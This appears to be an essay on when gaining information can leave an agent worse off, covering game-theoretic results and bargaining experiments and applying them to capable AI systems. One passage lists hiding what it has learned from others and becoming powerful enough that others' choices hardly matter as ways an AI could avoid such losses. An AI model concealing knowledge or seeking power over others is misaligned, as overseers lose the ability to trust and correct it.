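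Suppose the hand points to 1. The agent looks, rules out 3, and thinks that 4, 1 and 2 are equally likely. Two of the three are even, so it bets on even and loses 6. The same happens at every other position, so looking guarantees a loss. Yet an agent that knew how its eyesight worked, and noticed that it had ruled out 3, could infer that the hand was at 1. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, also treat inexact observation as a problem for Good's theorem. They recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do that.

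In both cases, an AI that reasons well and keeps accurate records of its own observations has less to fear from learning than most people do. It might still have reason to distrust text that someone wrote specifically to mislead it. That would be a reason to avoid the source or check its claims against other evidence, but not to give up the subject.

### When others act differently

Learning something can leave an agent worse off if other agents change what they do as a result, even if the agent maximises expected utility, has no wish to be ignorant and always uses information well. Economists have long illustrated this with two competing firms. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses the same case to introduce its more general results.

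Suppose that two firms sell an identical product, which they can make for nothing. The price is 12 minus their total output. If the first firm makes x units and the second makes y, the second firm's profit is

y × (12 − x − y).

For any given x, this is highest when y = (12 − x) ÷ 2. The first firm's position is the mirror image.

If the firms choose at the same time, each chooses the best output given what it expects the other to make. Both expectations are correct only when each firm makes 4 units. The price is then 12 − 8 = 4, and each firm earns 16.

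Now suppose the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, and the first firm knows this. The first firm can work out that if it makes x units, the second will make (12 − x) ÷ 2. The price will then also be (12 − x) ÷ 2, so the first firm will earn x × (12 − x) ÷ 2. This is highest when x = 6, so the first firm makes 6 units. The second firm sees this and makes 3, and the price falls to 3.

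| What the second firm sees | First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| The first firm's output | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

The second firm knows more than before but earns 7 less. Good's proof relies on an agent always being able to ignore what it learns, and the second firm can still make 4 units, as it would have without seeing the first firm's output. But the first firm has already made 6, so making 4 would bring the price down to 2 and earn the second firm only 8, less than the 9 it gets by making 3. The second firm therefore cannot, as Bertschinger and colleagues put it, credibly ignore what it sees.

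Information can also hurt everyone involved. The SIPTA slides use a two-player game from a textbook by Martin Osborne in which both players would rather one of them not learn something if the other would know he had learned it. A farmer and a merchant can be in the same situation. The farmer can sell her crop locally for 1 or entrust it to the merchant. If he sells it honestly, they get 2 each. He could instead smuggle it through one of two ports and leave her with nothing. He would get 3 at one port, but customs officers at the other would seize the cargo and he would get 0.

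As long as he thinks each port is equally likely to be the safe one, smuggling is worth only 1.5 to him on average, so he is honest and the farmer can trust him. If he learned which port was safe, smuggling would be worth 3, and she could no longer trust him. If she knew he had learned this, she would sell locally, so she would get 1 and he would get 0, leaving both worse off than if he had stayed ignorant.

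Conflict alone doesn't produce this effect. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, Young and Belmonte (2020) study games in which one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's choice. In their first example, two players, here called Ann and Bob, each choose between two options. If both choose the first, Bob pays Ann 1. If both choose the second, he pays her 2. If they choose differently, nobody pays. Without information, Ann does best by choosing at random, taking the first option two-thirds of the time, which gets her an average of 2/3 whatever Bob does.

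Now suppose Ann could learn Bob's choice for free. If he carried on as before, she would average 4/3. Once he knows that she will see his choice, he always picks the first option, where he loses least, and she gets 1. His reaction removes half of her gain but can't push her below 2/3, because she could ignore the information and choose at random as before. In a game of pure conflict like this one, where Bob loses whatever Ann wins, she has a policy that guarantees her a certain average whatever he does, and she can still follow it when she knows more.

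The two firms are playing a mixed-motive game, and so are the farmer and the merchant. In such games, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both firms want a high price, but each wants a larger share of the sales. The second firm gives way because insisting on its old output would hurt both firms. The merchant loses because he needs the farmer's willing cooperation.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that, in almost any game, some small change in who can observe what would give a player more information but a worse expected result, provided nothing restricts which changes are allowed. They also study when giving every player less information would leave every player better off. The results don't establish how common harmful changes are among the things an agent might learn. In practice, restrictions on what can change may rule out the harmful ones. Many games also have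 several equilibria, so a player may have no single expected result to compare before and after a change.

This reason for ignorance is the most likely of those considered here to apply to a capable AI. Caution that gets in the agent's own way, distrust of its later self and mistakes in reasoning all become less of a problem as an agent gets better at planning and self-control. An agent has a wish for ignorance only if someone has given it that wish. The second firm, by contrast, wants only profit, reasons perfectly and has no trouble controlling itself. Its good sense even works against it, since the first firm makes 6 units only because it can rely on the second to respond with 3. If the first firm knew that the second would stubbornly make 4 units whatever it saw, the first could do no better than to make 4 as well, and both would earn 16.

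A more capable AI would still suffer this loss, however well it used information, unless it changed its relations with the other party. It could, for example, hide what it had learned, commit itself beforehand, or become powerful enough that the other party's choices hardly mattered to it.

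## Does the harm come from knowing, or from being known to know?

The merchant in the earlier example does worse once he learns which port is safe, although the information is useful to him. He loses because the farmer, knowing he has learned it, keeps her crop. To see how much his knowledge and hers each matter, we need to work through the full game.

### Osborne's game

The SIPTA slides present Osborne's game with a row player in place of the farmer and a column player in place of the merchant. The full version adds that if the farmer sells her crop locally, the merchant carries a smaller load for somebody else. That load is worth only a fraction e of what hers would be worth to him, where e is above zero and at most one half.

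Each cell below gives the farmer's payoff first and the merchant's second.

| | Merchant sells honestly | Merchant smuggles through the safe port | Merchant smuggles through the watched port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer entrusts him with the crop | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Farmer sells locally | 1, 2e | 1, 3e | 1, 0 |

Suppose that e is 0.1. As before, an ignorant merchant does better by selling the farmer's crop honestly. He also does better by being honest with the smaller load, which brings him 0.2, compared with an average of 0.15 if he smuggles. Since he will be honest whatever the farmer does, she entrusts him with the crop, and each of them gets 2.

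Once he knows which port is safe, smuggling pays him more with either load, so he will smuggle no matter what she does. If she knows that he knows, she sells locally, and he gets 3e, which is 0.3. Even if e were one half, he would get only 1.5, less than the 2 he gets when ignorant. According to the slides, the result is the same if the farmer also learns which port is safe.

Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* considers a third version, in which the merchant learns which port is safe but the farmer wrongly believes he doesn't know. She entrusts him with the crop, as she would an ignorant merchant. He smuggles it through the safe port and gets 3.

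These are the merchant's payoffs when he makes the best choice he can:

| | Merchant ignorant | Merchant informed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer entrusts him with the crop | 2 | 3 |
| Farmer sells locally | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The informed merchant does better in both rows. Whatever probability he assigns to the farmer selling locally, knowing the safe port raises his expected payoff by half if that probability stays the same. When he learns openly, the probability changes because the farmer changes her mind. The knowledge alone would raise his payoff from 2 to 3, but her change of mind lowers it to 0.3.

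The used-car trade works in a similar way. In George Akerlof's account, buyers suspect that a dealer knows which of his cars are bad, so they refuse to pay the price of a good one, and the dealer loses sales. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* points out two ways to repair such a market. The dealer can share what he knows, for example through certification and a warranty, or he can be made as ignorant as his customers. Ignorance would help him only if customers believed he didn't know which cars were bad.

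### Neyman's theorem

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected to the usual way of showing that information can hurt a player. Economists solve one game in which the player is ignorant and another in which the player is informed, then compare the results. In the farmer's case, however, two things change between the games, since the merchant knows more about the ports and the farmer also knows more about the merchant.

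Neyman argued that we should instead treat both situations as parts of one larger game, in which the players lack complete information. He proved that if one player gets more detailed information while everyone else's stays the same, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

In the merchant's case, we can suppose that a customs officer sometimes tells him which port is safe. The farmer knows how often this happens, but not whether it has happened this time. If the chance of a tip is 30 percent, entrusting him with the crop gives her an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so she does it. The merchant then gets 2 without a tip and 3 with one. If the chance is 60 percent, entrusting him gives her an average of only 0.8, so she sells locally. He then gets 0.2 without a tip and 0.3 with one. The merchant therefore does better if she thinks tips are rare, but he gains from receiving one whatever she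 thinks.

The farmer cannot tell whether the merchant has had a tip, so she must act the same way in either case. Good's proof then applies to the merchant just as it does to the oil company.

Put another way, knowledge gives a player more strategies. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that the two are formally equivalent, so we can always represent having more strategies as having more information. A merchant who learns which port is safe gains the ability to smuggle safely. The farmer stops trusting him for the same reason she would if he bought a ship fast enough to outrun customs. In both cases, he would have lost nothing if she had not known about his new ability.

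The theorem makes the demanding assumption that everyone else's information stays the same, including what they know about the player's own learning. It therefore doesn't cover a player who learns something in public or whose rivals receive the same news. It also assumes equilibrium, where nobody is systematically mistaken about what the others do. The 3 that Liu's merchant earns depends on the farmer holding a false belief, which she would presumably give up after losing a few crops.

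Finally, the player must be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Liu also describes a player who uses a range of probabilities, like the agent with the coin and the sealed envelope. Because of dilation, this player prefers not to learn a particular fact even if nobody else would find out that it had. Secrecy works by preventing other people from reacting to what an agent knows, so it can't correct a rule that leads the agent to use that knowledge badly.

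### Where the exceptions occur

Learning something openly does not always provoke a harmful reaction. The earlier game between Ann and Bob was zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) note in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* that receiving more information in any such game never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff, even if the opponent knows the player has received it.

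The result protects a player who learns alone. A companion paper, *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (2003), gives an example in which the opponent learns the same thing. Ann and Bob again choose between two options each, but a coin toss now decides the rules. If it lands heads, Bob pays Ann 1 only if both choose the first option. If it lands tails, he pays her 1 whenever they choose the same option.

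| Who sees the coin before choosing | Ann's average winnings |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 |
| Only Ann | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/4 |

If neither sees the coin, Ann does best by choosing the first option a third of the time. If only she sees it, she can choose the first option on heads and the second on tails, and win half the time whatever Bob does. If both see it, Bob chooses the second option on heads and pays nothing. On tails, they both choose at random and she wins half the time. Ann should therefore look at the coin if she can do so alone, but she would pay to stop someone from announcing the result to them both.

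Conflict can even make otherwise useless information valuable. *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019) considers a signal that is unrelated to the state of the world but related to what the opponent has observed. Someone making a decision alone would have no use for this signal, but it is valuable in some zero-sum games because it helps a player predict what the opponent will do.

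At the other extreme are situations in which everyone wants the same outcome. Two rescuers looking for a lost hiker have no reason to hide what they know about the hiker's route from each other, since neither would use it against the other. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, prove a general result of this kind for games in which one outcome gives every player the highest payoff possible, given everything the players know. That outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which the players know less gives any of them more. However, the players may not reach the best equilibrium. The two rescuers might search the same valley because each expected the other to take the next one.

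They also prove a partial converse. For any range of possible payoffs in which no single outcome is best for everyone, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player does better when the players have less information. Differing interests therefore make exceptions possible, but it doesn't follow that every game with differing interests has one that matters.

A player can therefore lose by openly learning something that others do not learn only in mixed-motive games. The player must need something from the others, as the merchant needs the farmer's crop, and the others must have reason to withhold it once they know what the player has learned. The same can happen with advice. Investigating a subject before consulting an expert who has their own interests could backfire, because what the expert chooses to reveal may depend on what the listener already knows. *In Simple Communication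 Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) finds that such investigation does not always help the listener, even when the listener has only two actions to choose from.

### A harmful change in almost any game

All this seems to conflict with a theorem by Bertschinger and colleagues, which shows that in almost any game some gain in information would be harmful, if nothing restricts how the game may change. The theorem covers even zero-sum games, where Lehrer and Rosenberg say that more information never hurts.

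Both results are correct because "more information" means something different in each. For Lehrer and Rosenberg, a player has more information if they learn everything they would have learned before, plus something else. Bertschinger and colleagues measure information with a single number, such as a number of bits. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) By this measure, a player can gain information overall while losing some that was more useful.

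This can happen even when no other agents are involved. The oil company's 80 percent test provides about 0.24 bits of information about whether there is oil, and is worth 17. Suppose the company replaces it with a test that never misses oil but wrongly reports it at 40 percent of dry sites. The new test provides about 0.30 bits but is worth only 30 − 14 = 16, because the company now drills more dry holes. The company still has no reason to stay ignorant, and it should accept the new test if it can have it for free in addition to the old one.

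The general argument is geometrical and uses a map on which each point represents one way of setting the amount of noise in everything the player observes. At any point, there is a direction in which the player's information increases fastest and a direction in which the expected payoff increases fastest. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these were exactly the same. When they differ, some small step increases the player's information but lowers the expected payoff.

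In a mixed-motive game, a player can lose without exchanging useful information for something less useful. Bertschinger and colleagues study a version of the two-firm example in which the second firm sees the first firm's output imperfectly. Depending on the level of noise, a slightly clearer view can help both firms, hurt both, or help either one and hurt the other. The theorem is too general for us to dismiss the merchant and the second firm as contrived examples.

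However, the theorem is about how many games contain a harmful change, not how much of what a player could learn in any one game is harmful. A single bad direction on the map is enough to satisfy it. By the same geometry, another small step increases both the player's information and payoff, unless the two directions of fastest increase are exactly opposite. In each of a hundred negotiations, a negotiator might find one fact that it would be better not to be seen learning. Exceptions would then be very common, but each might concern only another party's lowest acceptable price.

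The theorem is also consistent with Neyman's. Bertschinger and colleagues treat what each player can observe as part of the rules of the game, and all the players adjust when those rules change. Neyman holds the other players' information fixed, so they have nothing to adjust to.

### Learning that others cannot see

Harm from others' reactions therefore gives an agent reason to avoid learning something only if others can observe the learning or will later discover it.

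Keeping knowledge secret can be harder than acquiring it secretly, because using it may give it away. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested this by having participants play zero-sum games of one to five rounds. In one game, chance picks one of two payoff tables, and only one player learns which. In a single round, that player earns an average of 5 by using this knowledge, compared with 2.5 without it. But the opponent sees every move, so if the informed player always makes the best move for the current round, the opponent can work out the table after the first round, and the informed player earns nothing from then on. Over five rounds, this strategy earns an average of 1 per round. Choosing at random, as if ignorant, still earns an average of 2.5, and in a very long series the informed player can do no better.

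The participants found it hard to ignore what they knew and gave away more than they should have, but having the information never made them worse off on average. A player loses nothing by learning if they can still behave exactly as an ignorant player would, though the knowledge may be of little use. Likewise, the merchant could learn which port is safe and keep selling honestly every season without the farmer suspecting anything.

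The farmer may suspect the merchant even if he stays ignorant. Suppose she knows that he can find out which port is safe, for free and without her noticing. Whatever she does, he gets a higher payoff by finding out, so she assumes he will and sells locally. The merchant then gets 0.3. If he were unable to learn, she would trust him and he would get 2. But since he can learn, choosing not to would only lower his payoff from 0.3 to 0.2, because she can't see that choice and so won't reward it.

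This would change if learning were expensive. If it cost the merchant 1.2 to find out which port is safe, smuggling the farmer's crop would leave him with 1.8, less than the 2 he gets by selling honestly. He would then not find out even if nobody was watching, and the farmer could trust him without proof of his ignorance. But others are more likely to assume that an agent knows if it can learn easily and out of sight, and as long as they do, it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

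## How does ignorance work as a commitment, and do people use it?

If the merchant could prove to the farmer that he had no way of learning which port was safe, his ignorance would work as a commitment, because she could count on him to be honest. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explained how bargainers can gain by limiting their own options, for example by being out of reach when the other side has something to say. Researchers have since tested whether people bargaining for real money would choose to stay ignorant.

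### Messages that cannot arrive

In Schelling's basic example of a commitment, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see this, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

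If both sides could bind themselves this easily, whoever did so first would win. But suppose they bargain by post, and each letter binds its sender as soon as he signs it. Each side then risks signing a demand that clashes with one already on its way, and if that happens there is no sale. Schelling points out that someone who can't receive letters may have the advantage, provided the other side knows it. No letter can change his demand, so the other side can avoid a clash only by holding back its own.

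Threats work in a similar way. Schelling is mainly interested in threats that people would rather not carry out, such as a threat to call a costly strike over a few cents in wages. The person making such a threat gains only if the target hears of it and acts differently as a result.

Suppose a racketeer can demand 3 from a shopkeeper and bind himself to wreck her shop if she doesn't pay. Wrecking it would do her 8 worth of damage and leave him 1 worse off because of the effort and risk.

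1. If the demand reaches her, she pays, because losing 3 is better than losing 8. The racketeer gains 3.
2. If it doesn't reach her, she pays nothing. The racketeer has to wreck the shop and loses 1.
3. If he knows beforehand that it can't reach her, he expects to lose 1 by threatening her and nothing by leaving her alone. He leaves her alone.

Being hard to reach may not be enough. If the demand gets through with probability p, the racketeer's expected gain is 3p − (1 − p), which is above zero whenever p is more than a quarter. If he could reach her half the time, he would still make the threat. She would lose 3 when the demand got through and 8 when it didn't, for an average loss of 5.5, compared with 3 if he could always reach her.

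The shopkeeper gains by being out of town only if the racketeer finds out before he commits himself. Schelling notes that being away does no good once the messenger is at the door with a threat that the sender can't withdraw. But she doesn't have to hide her motive. If she cut her telephone line, the racketeer would have no way to deliver a threat, even if he knew that was why she cut it.

A government can protect its negotiators in much the same way by giving them narrow instructions. Schelling imagines two countries bargaining over tariffs on cheese and cars. One might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff unless it gets its way, but if the other country's representatives have no authority even to consider other goods, it has to save that threat for another occasion.

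The racketeer's target avoids learning that a particular person has committed himself to a particular act unless she pays. She can know that racketeers exist, what they usually charge and how they wreck shops, and still be safe from this one as long as he can't tell her what he wants.

### A demand the responder does not see

A simple bargaining game applies the same idea to an ordinary demand. A proposer and a responder can share 10. The proposer demands a whole number, and then the responder does the same. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

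If the responder sees the proposer's demand, he can only choose between what she has left and nothing. When she asks for 9, he does best by asking for 1. She can work this out, so she asks for 9. (She might even ask for 10, since he would then get nothing whatever he did.)

Now suppose he can't see her demand, and she knows this and expects him to ask for 5. She can no longer make him ask for less by asking for more.

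| Proposer's demand | What she gets if the responder sees it | What she gets if he can't see it and asks for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |

Her best demand falls from 9 to 5, and his share rises from 1 to 5. He has chosen not to learn one number, but he still knows how much there is to share and how the game works.

But she need not expect him to ask for 5. If he thought she would ask for 9, he would do best to ask for 1, and any two demands that add up to exactly 10 are an equilibrium. Poulsen and Roos (2009) analyse this game in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* and assume that the players settle on an equal split because it stands out. The responder's ignorance stops the proposer from dictating the result by moving first, but it doesn't guarantee him half, because the result then depends on what the two expect of each other. Even if they settled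 on 9 for her and 1 for him, he would get as much as he would by looking. The risk is that their demands will add up to more than 10 and leave them both with nothing.

As with the merchant, the advantage disappears if the other side can't see the ignorance. A proposer who can't tell whether the responder will look assumes he will and asks for 9. If the responder secretly refuses to look and asks for 5, the responder gets nothing.

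### Learning not to look

Poulsen and Roos had 254 people play the game in Copenhagen, with 100 points to share instead of 10. Each person played 15 rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each time. In one version, with 72 participants, the responder decided in advance whether to see the demand, and the proposer learned his decision. In a second, with 44, the responder also decided in advance, but the proposer did not learn his decision. In a third, with 74, the responder always saw the demand. In the last, with 64, the responder decided whether to look after the proposer had made her demand, and few responders chose not to.

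When proposers could see whether responders chose to look, fewer than 40 percent of responders initially refused to look, but more than 85 percent refused towards the end. When proposers couldn't see the choice, an average of 18 percent refused. Responders seem to have learned partly from results, since those who had earned more by not looking were more likely to refuse again.

These are the average points per round:

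| Version | Responder | Responder's points | Proposer's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer sees the choice | Did not look | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Proposer sees the choice | Looked | 31.2 | 45.9 |
| Proposer does not see the choice | Did not look | 21.4 | 23.8 |
| Proposer does not see the choice | Looked | 33.7 | 46.6 |
| No choice | Always saw the demand | 34.6 | 48.9 |

Comparing the top two rows could be misleading, because the responders who refused to look may have differed in other ways from those who looked. But all responders in the first version, whether or not they looked, averaged about 42 points, well above the 34.6 that responders earned when they had no choice. This suggests that having the option benefited responders.

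Responders who publicly refused to look earned about 12 points more than those who always saw the demand, while the proposers facing them earned only about 3 points less. Most of the gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Unlike the responder in the theory, real people often turn down a small share out of resentment. In the group with no choice, 70 percent of responders facing a demand for 80 asked for more than the remaining 20, so both got nothing. Proposers seem to have anticipated some of this, since they asked for about 60 on average rather than 99. When a responder publicly refused to look, the proposer asked for exactly 50 about 90 percent of the time, which left little reason for a deal to fail.

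The experiment supports the theory's prediction about who should avoid looking, and when. It also shows that people don't find the idea obvious, even in a simple game with quick feedback, and they may take longer to learn it in more complicated settings. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann in which two competing firms could choose their output early or wait. Choosing early was always better, yet many participants waited, and the share who waited fell very slowly. An agent that could work out such games in advance wouldn't need practice to learn what to do.

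### Ignorance as an excuse

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested a broader claim from Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that ignorance can help a player "if it is recognized and taken into account by an opponent." In their game, a proposer offers one of two options, and a responder accepts or refuses. If he refuses, both get nothing. The proposer may not know how her offer would affect the responder.

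| | Proposer gets | Responder gets in case 1 | Responder gets in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | €6 | €1 | €5 |
| Option B | €4 | €5 | €1 |

The two cases are equally likely, and the responder always knows which one applies. The proposer always prefers option A, which suits both players in case 2 but leaves the responder with only €1 in case 1.

If responders cared only about money, they would accept either option in either case, and the proposer would gain nothing by being ignorant. Her ignorance can help only if responders sometimes refuse a bad offer because they resent it, and resent it less when she didn't know it was bad.

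Conrads and Irlenbusch had 592 people in Cologne each play one of five versions of the game once. In two versions, the experimenters decided whether the proposer would know which case applied. In the other three, she could choose to find out for free. In one of these, the responder learned whether she had chosen to find out. In another, he learned only whether she knew, and her attempts to find out failed half the time, so he could not tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried. In the third, he learned neither.

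In case 1, responders were willing to accept option A this often:

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Accepted option A |
|---|---|
| The experimenters had told her the case | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| The experimenters had kept her ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| She had chosen to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| She had chosen not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| She had tried to find out and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
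| She was ignorant, but might have tried to find out | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Nothing about whether she knew | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Among proposers who had a choice, ignorance helped most when responders couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. It helped even more when proposers had no choice. But the groups were small, and in simple comparisons none of these differences in acceptance between informed and ignorant proposers is significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence for a difference between openly choosing to know and openly choosing not to know is especially weak.

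Proposers kept ignorant by the experimenters earned €5.69 on average, compared with €5.19 for those who knew. When attempts to find out could fail, ignorant proposers earned €5.20 and informed ones €4.83. Both differences are statistically significant, but acceptance rates explain only part of them. Many proposers who knew that option A would leave the responder with €1 chose to give up €2 by offering option B instead.

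About a quarter of proposers chose ignorance when the responder might learn that they were ignorant. Only 4 out of 32 did when he would not learn this. This suggests that some proposers wanted an excuse to show the responder, and were not just sparing their own feelings. Their beliefs also support this explanation. When the responder would learn of the choice, 19 of the 23 who stayed ignorant expected him to accept option A in case 1, but only 26 of the 72 who found out thought he would accept it from an ignorant proposer.

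Whether ignorance works as an excuse depends on the proposer's motive. The responder in Cologne may care whether the proposer could have known better, as people often do when someone avoids knowledge to escape blame, but the excuse wouldn't help with a responder who cared only about the money. Motive doesn't matter for protection from threats, because the racketeer only needs to know that his message won't arrive.

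### Choosing not to see an unfair split

People also decline to find out how badly someone has treated them. Researchers studied this in an online experiment published in 2024, using the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The 1,370 participants, all in the United States, played the responder, and each was offered 10 or 30 cents out of a dollar. About half knew the total. The other 698 knew only that it was either a dollar or twice the offer, and they could click a button to find out which.

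About 53 percent of these 698 chose not to find out. Only 6 percent of them refused the offer, compared with 39 percent of those who did find out. This may simply be because people who were going to accept anyway saw no need to look, while those prepared to refuse wanted to check first. Ignorance doesn't seem to have made people more accepting. Overall, 21 percent of the group that could choose refused, as did 19 percent of the group that knew the total from the start, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

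This kind of ignorance isn't a commitment, because the researchers told responders that the proposer would not learn whether they had looked, so she couldn't adjust her offer. Had she known that a responder hadn't looked, she might well have offered less, since a responder who doesn't know the total can't tell that an offer is stingy. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which bargainers made lower offers when they knew the other side didn't know the total.

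A responder can therefore gain when others know that he hasn't seen the demand, because he can't give way to a demand he hasn't seen. But he can lose when they know that he hasn't seen the total, because without it he can't recognise an unfair offer. Someone who wanted to use ignorance as a commitment would have to choose the right fact to avoid.

### What the other side has to do

For ignorance to work as a commitment, the other side must notice it, believe it, be unable to undo it, and act differently because of it.

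People can make their ignorance visible to others. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, so that the crowd can see that no threats are getting through. If the other side doesn't notice the ignorance, it can leave a person worse off. The racketeer who wrongly thinks his demand has arrived will wreck the shop, and the proposer who wrongly thinks the responder has looked will ask for too much.

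Getting the other side to believe that one is ignorant is harder, and the experimenters largely did this for the participants. In Copenhagen, a computer hid the demand from any responder who had chosen not to see it and reported this to the proposer. In Cologne, responders could rely on what the experimenters told them about the proposer. Outside a laboratory, a negotiator who says she hasn't read the other side's letter may have read it, and the other side knows she would have good reason to lie.

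Ignorance also works as a commitment only if the other side can still change course and would gain by doing so. A proposer who has already committed to asking for 9 can't lower her demand when she hears that the responder isn't looking. If he then asks for 5, they both get nothing. Schelling warns that even genuine ignorance leaves both sides worse off if it fails to convince the person making the threat before he commits.

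Finally, the other side often has a motive to undo the commitment. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could offer the person who holds the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it. Ignorance can be even easier to undo, because telling the ignorant party the fact may be enough. If the proposer in the demand game could show the responder that she had irrevocably asked for 9, he would be back to choosing between 1 and nothing. In the Cologne game, a responder who could speak could remove the proposer's excuse by telling her that option A left him with €1. The experimenters in Copenhagen prevented this by seating people in separate cubicles and forbidding them to talk. Elsewhere, the ignorant party has to keep avoiding the fact while someone who knows it tries to tell them.

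## How much learning does a reason for ignorance rule out?

A responder who refuses to look at the proposer's demand gives up very little knowledge. Seeing the demand could hurt him only because this proposer would react to his looking, and only until he has made his own demand. After that, he can safely look at hers.

### Why the exceptions seem narrow

In most of the earlier examples, from the merchant's safe port to the ending of the mystery play, learning one particular thing has negative value for an agent that gains from learning most other things. We can call such a case a local exception. It changes what the agent learns but doesn't weaken its reasons to learn everything else.

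Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, gave 384 people the chance to avoid learning one number, how many rounds of a prisoners' dilemma they would play. In a prisoners' dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, mutual cooperation paid the two players 11 and 14, and mutual defection paid them 6 and 8. People who know which round is the last tend to stop cooperating as it approaches. Before the first round, each player could say whether they wanted to know the number of rounds. Even those who didn't find out knew all the payoffs and that the game would last between 7 and 17 rounds.

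Pairs in which neither player knew the number of rounds cooperated more in the first and last rounds. But they cooperated less in the middle, perhaps because any round might have been the last, and their average earnings were no higher. Not knowing the number of rounds therefore had some of the effect that the theory predicts.

### A thousand questions

An invented example shows how much a few local exceptions matter. An agent can look up the answers to 1,000 questions. It gains 1 unit of value from each of 980 answers and loses 10 from each of the other 20, and these values add up.

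The agent gets 0 if it learns nothing, 980 − 200 = 780 if it learns everything, and 980 if it skips only the 20 harmful questions. The best policy leaves out 2 percent of the questions, and learning everything is far better than learning nothing.

Now suppose the agent knows that 20 of the answers are harmful but can't tell which. A question picked at random is still worth 0.78 on average, so it should look up all 1,000. It should skip a question only if the chance that the answer is harmful is above one in eleven, because the likely gain of 1 then no longer makes up for the possible loss of 10. Even a rough warning sign could justify skipping some questions. If a sign picks out 120 questions that include all the harmful ones, each of the 120 has a one-in-six chance of being harmful. The agent should skip them all, which gets it 880 instead of 780.

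### What it takes to choose ignorance well

To do better than 780, then, the agent needs to know something about where the harm comes from. When it comes from other people's reactions, the agent needs to know who is watching and what they will do. For example, if the farmer could never find out what the merchant had learned, staying ignorant would only hurt the merchant.

According to Bruttel and colleagues, a person who chooses ignorance must resist the habit of reading whatever they are offered, see that knowing less can help, and expect the other player to see this too. The researchers doubted that most people would manage all three. In their experiment, cooperation in the middle rounds fell especially fast among ignorant players who didn't know that their partner had also wanted to stay ignorant.

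An agent that wanted to use ignorance skilfully would therefore have more reason to study bargaining, the people it deals with, and how they monitor it. Some of this research might be risky too, since asking whether a racketeer is about to make a demand could lead the agent to receive it. Usually, though, the agent only needs to recognise the kind of message to avoid.

Learning can also harm an agent that knows too little to interpret what it learns. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, considers an agent that has correct probabilities for every event it is aware of but is unaware of some others. It may misinterpret information and choose badly as a result, so the information has negative value. This doesn't give the agent much reason to stay ignorant, because it doesn't realise that it is overlooking anything. Someone who did realise this could advise the agent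 to ignore the information, but could also tell it what it had missed.

### Facts that give each other away

The example so far assumes that the agent can skip one question without affecting the others. But a good reasoner may infer a fact it declined to look up, and to prevent this it may have to avoid learning other facts as well.

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, published his genome but asked for one gene to be left out. In *On Jim Watson's APOE status*, Nyholt, Yu and Visscher (2008) say he was concerned about the gene's link with late-onset Alzheimer's disease. They also argue that such information is hard to hide. According to *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (2013), the three researchers recovered the missing information from markers about 15,000 DNA letters away.

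This is possible because people often inherit nearby variants together. *The Chills and Thrills of Whole Genome Sequencing* (2013) gives the probability of finding two variants together as pq + D, where p and q are their separate probabilities and D measures how far they depart from independence. Suppose each has a probability of 0.2. If they were independent, seeing one would leave the probability of the other at 0.2. If D is 0.12, the probability of finding both is 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, so seeing one raises the probability of the other to 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8.

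After this discovery, about two million letters around the gene were removed from the published genome. That is a lot to remove to protect one fact, but it is less than 0.1% of the roughly three billion letters in a human genome.

AI systems can make inferences of this kind without anyone asking them to. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, extra training on distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled places, and no training example gave a labelled place's real name. The models could still often identify City 50337 as Paris, or answer questions about its country and food. They did so without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related work in which models inferred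 what behaviour their own training was teaching them.

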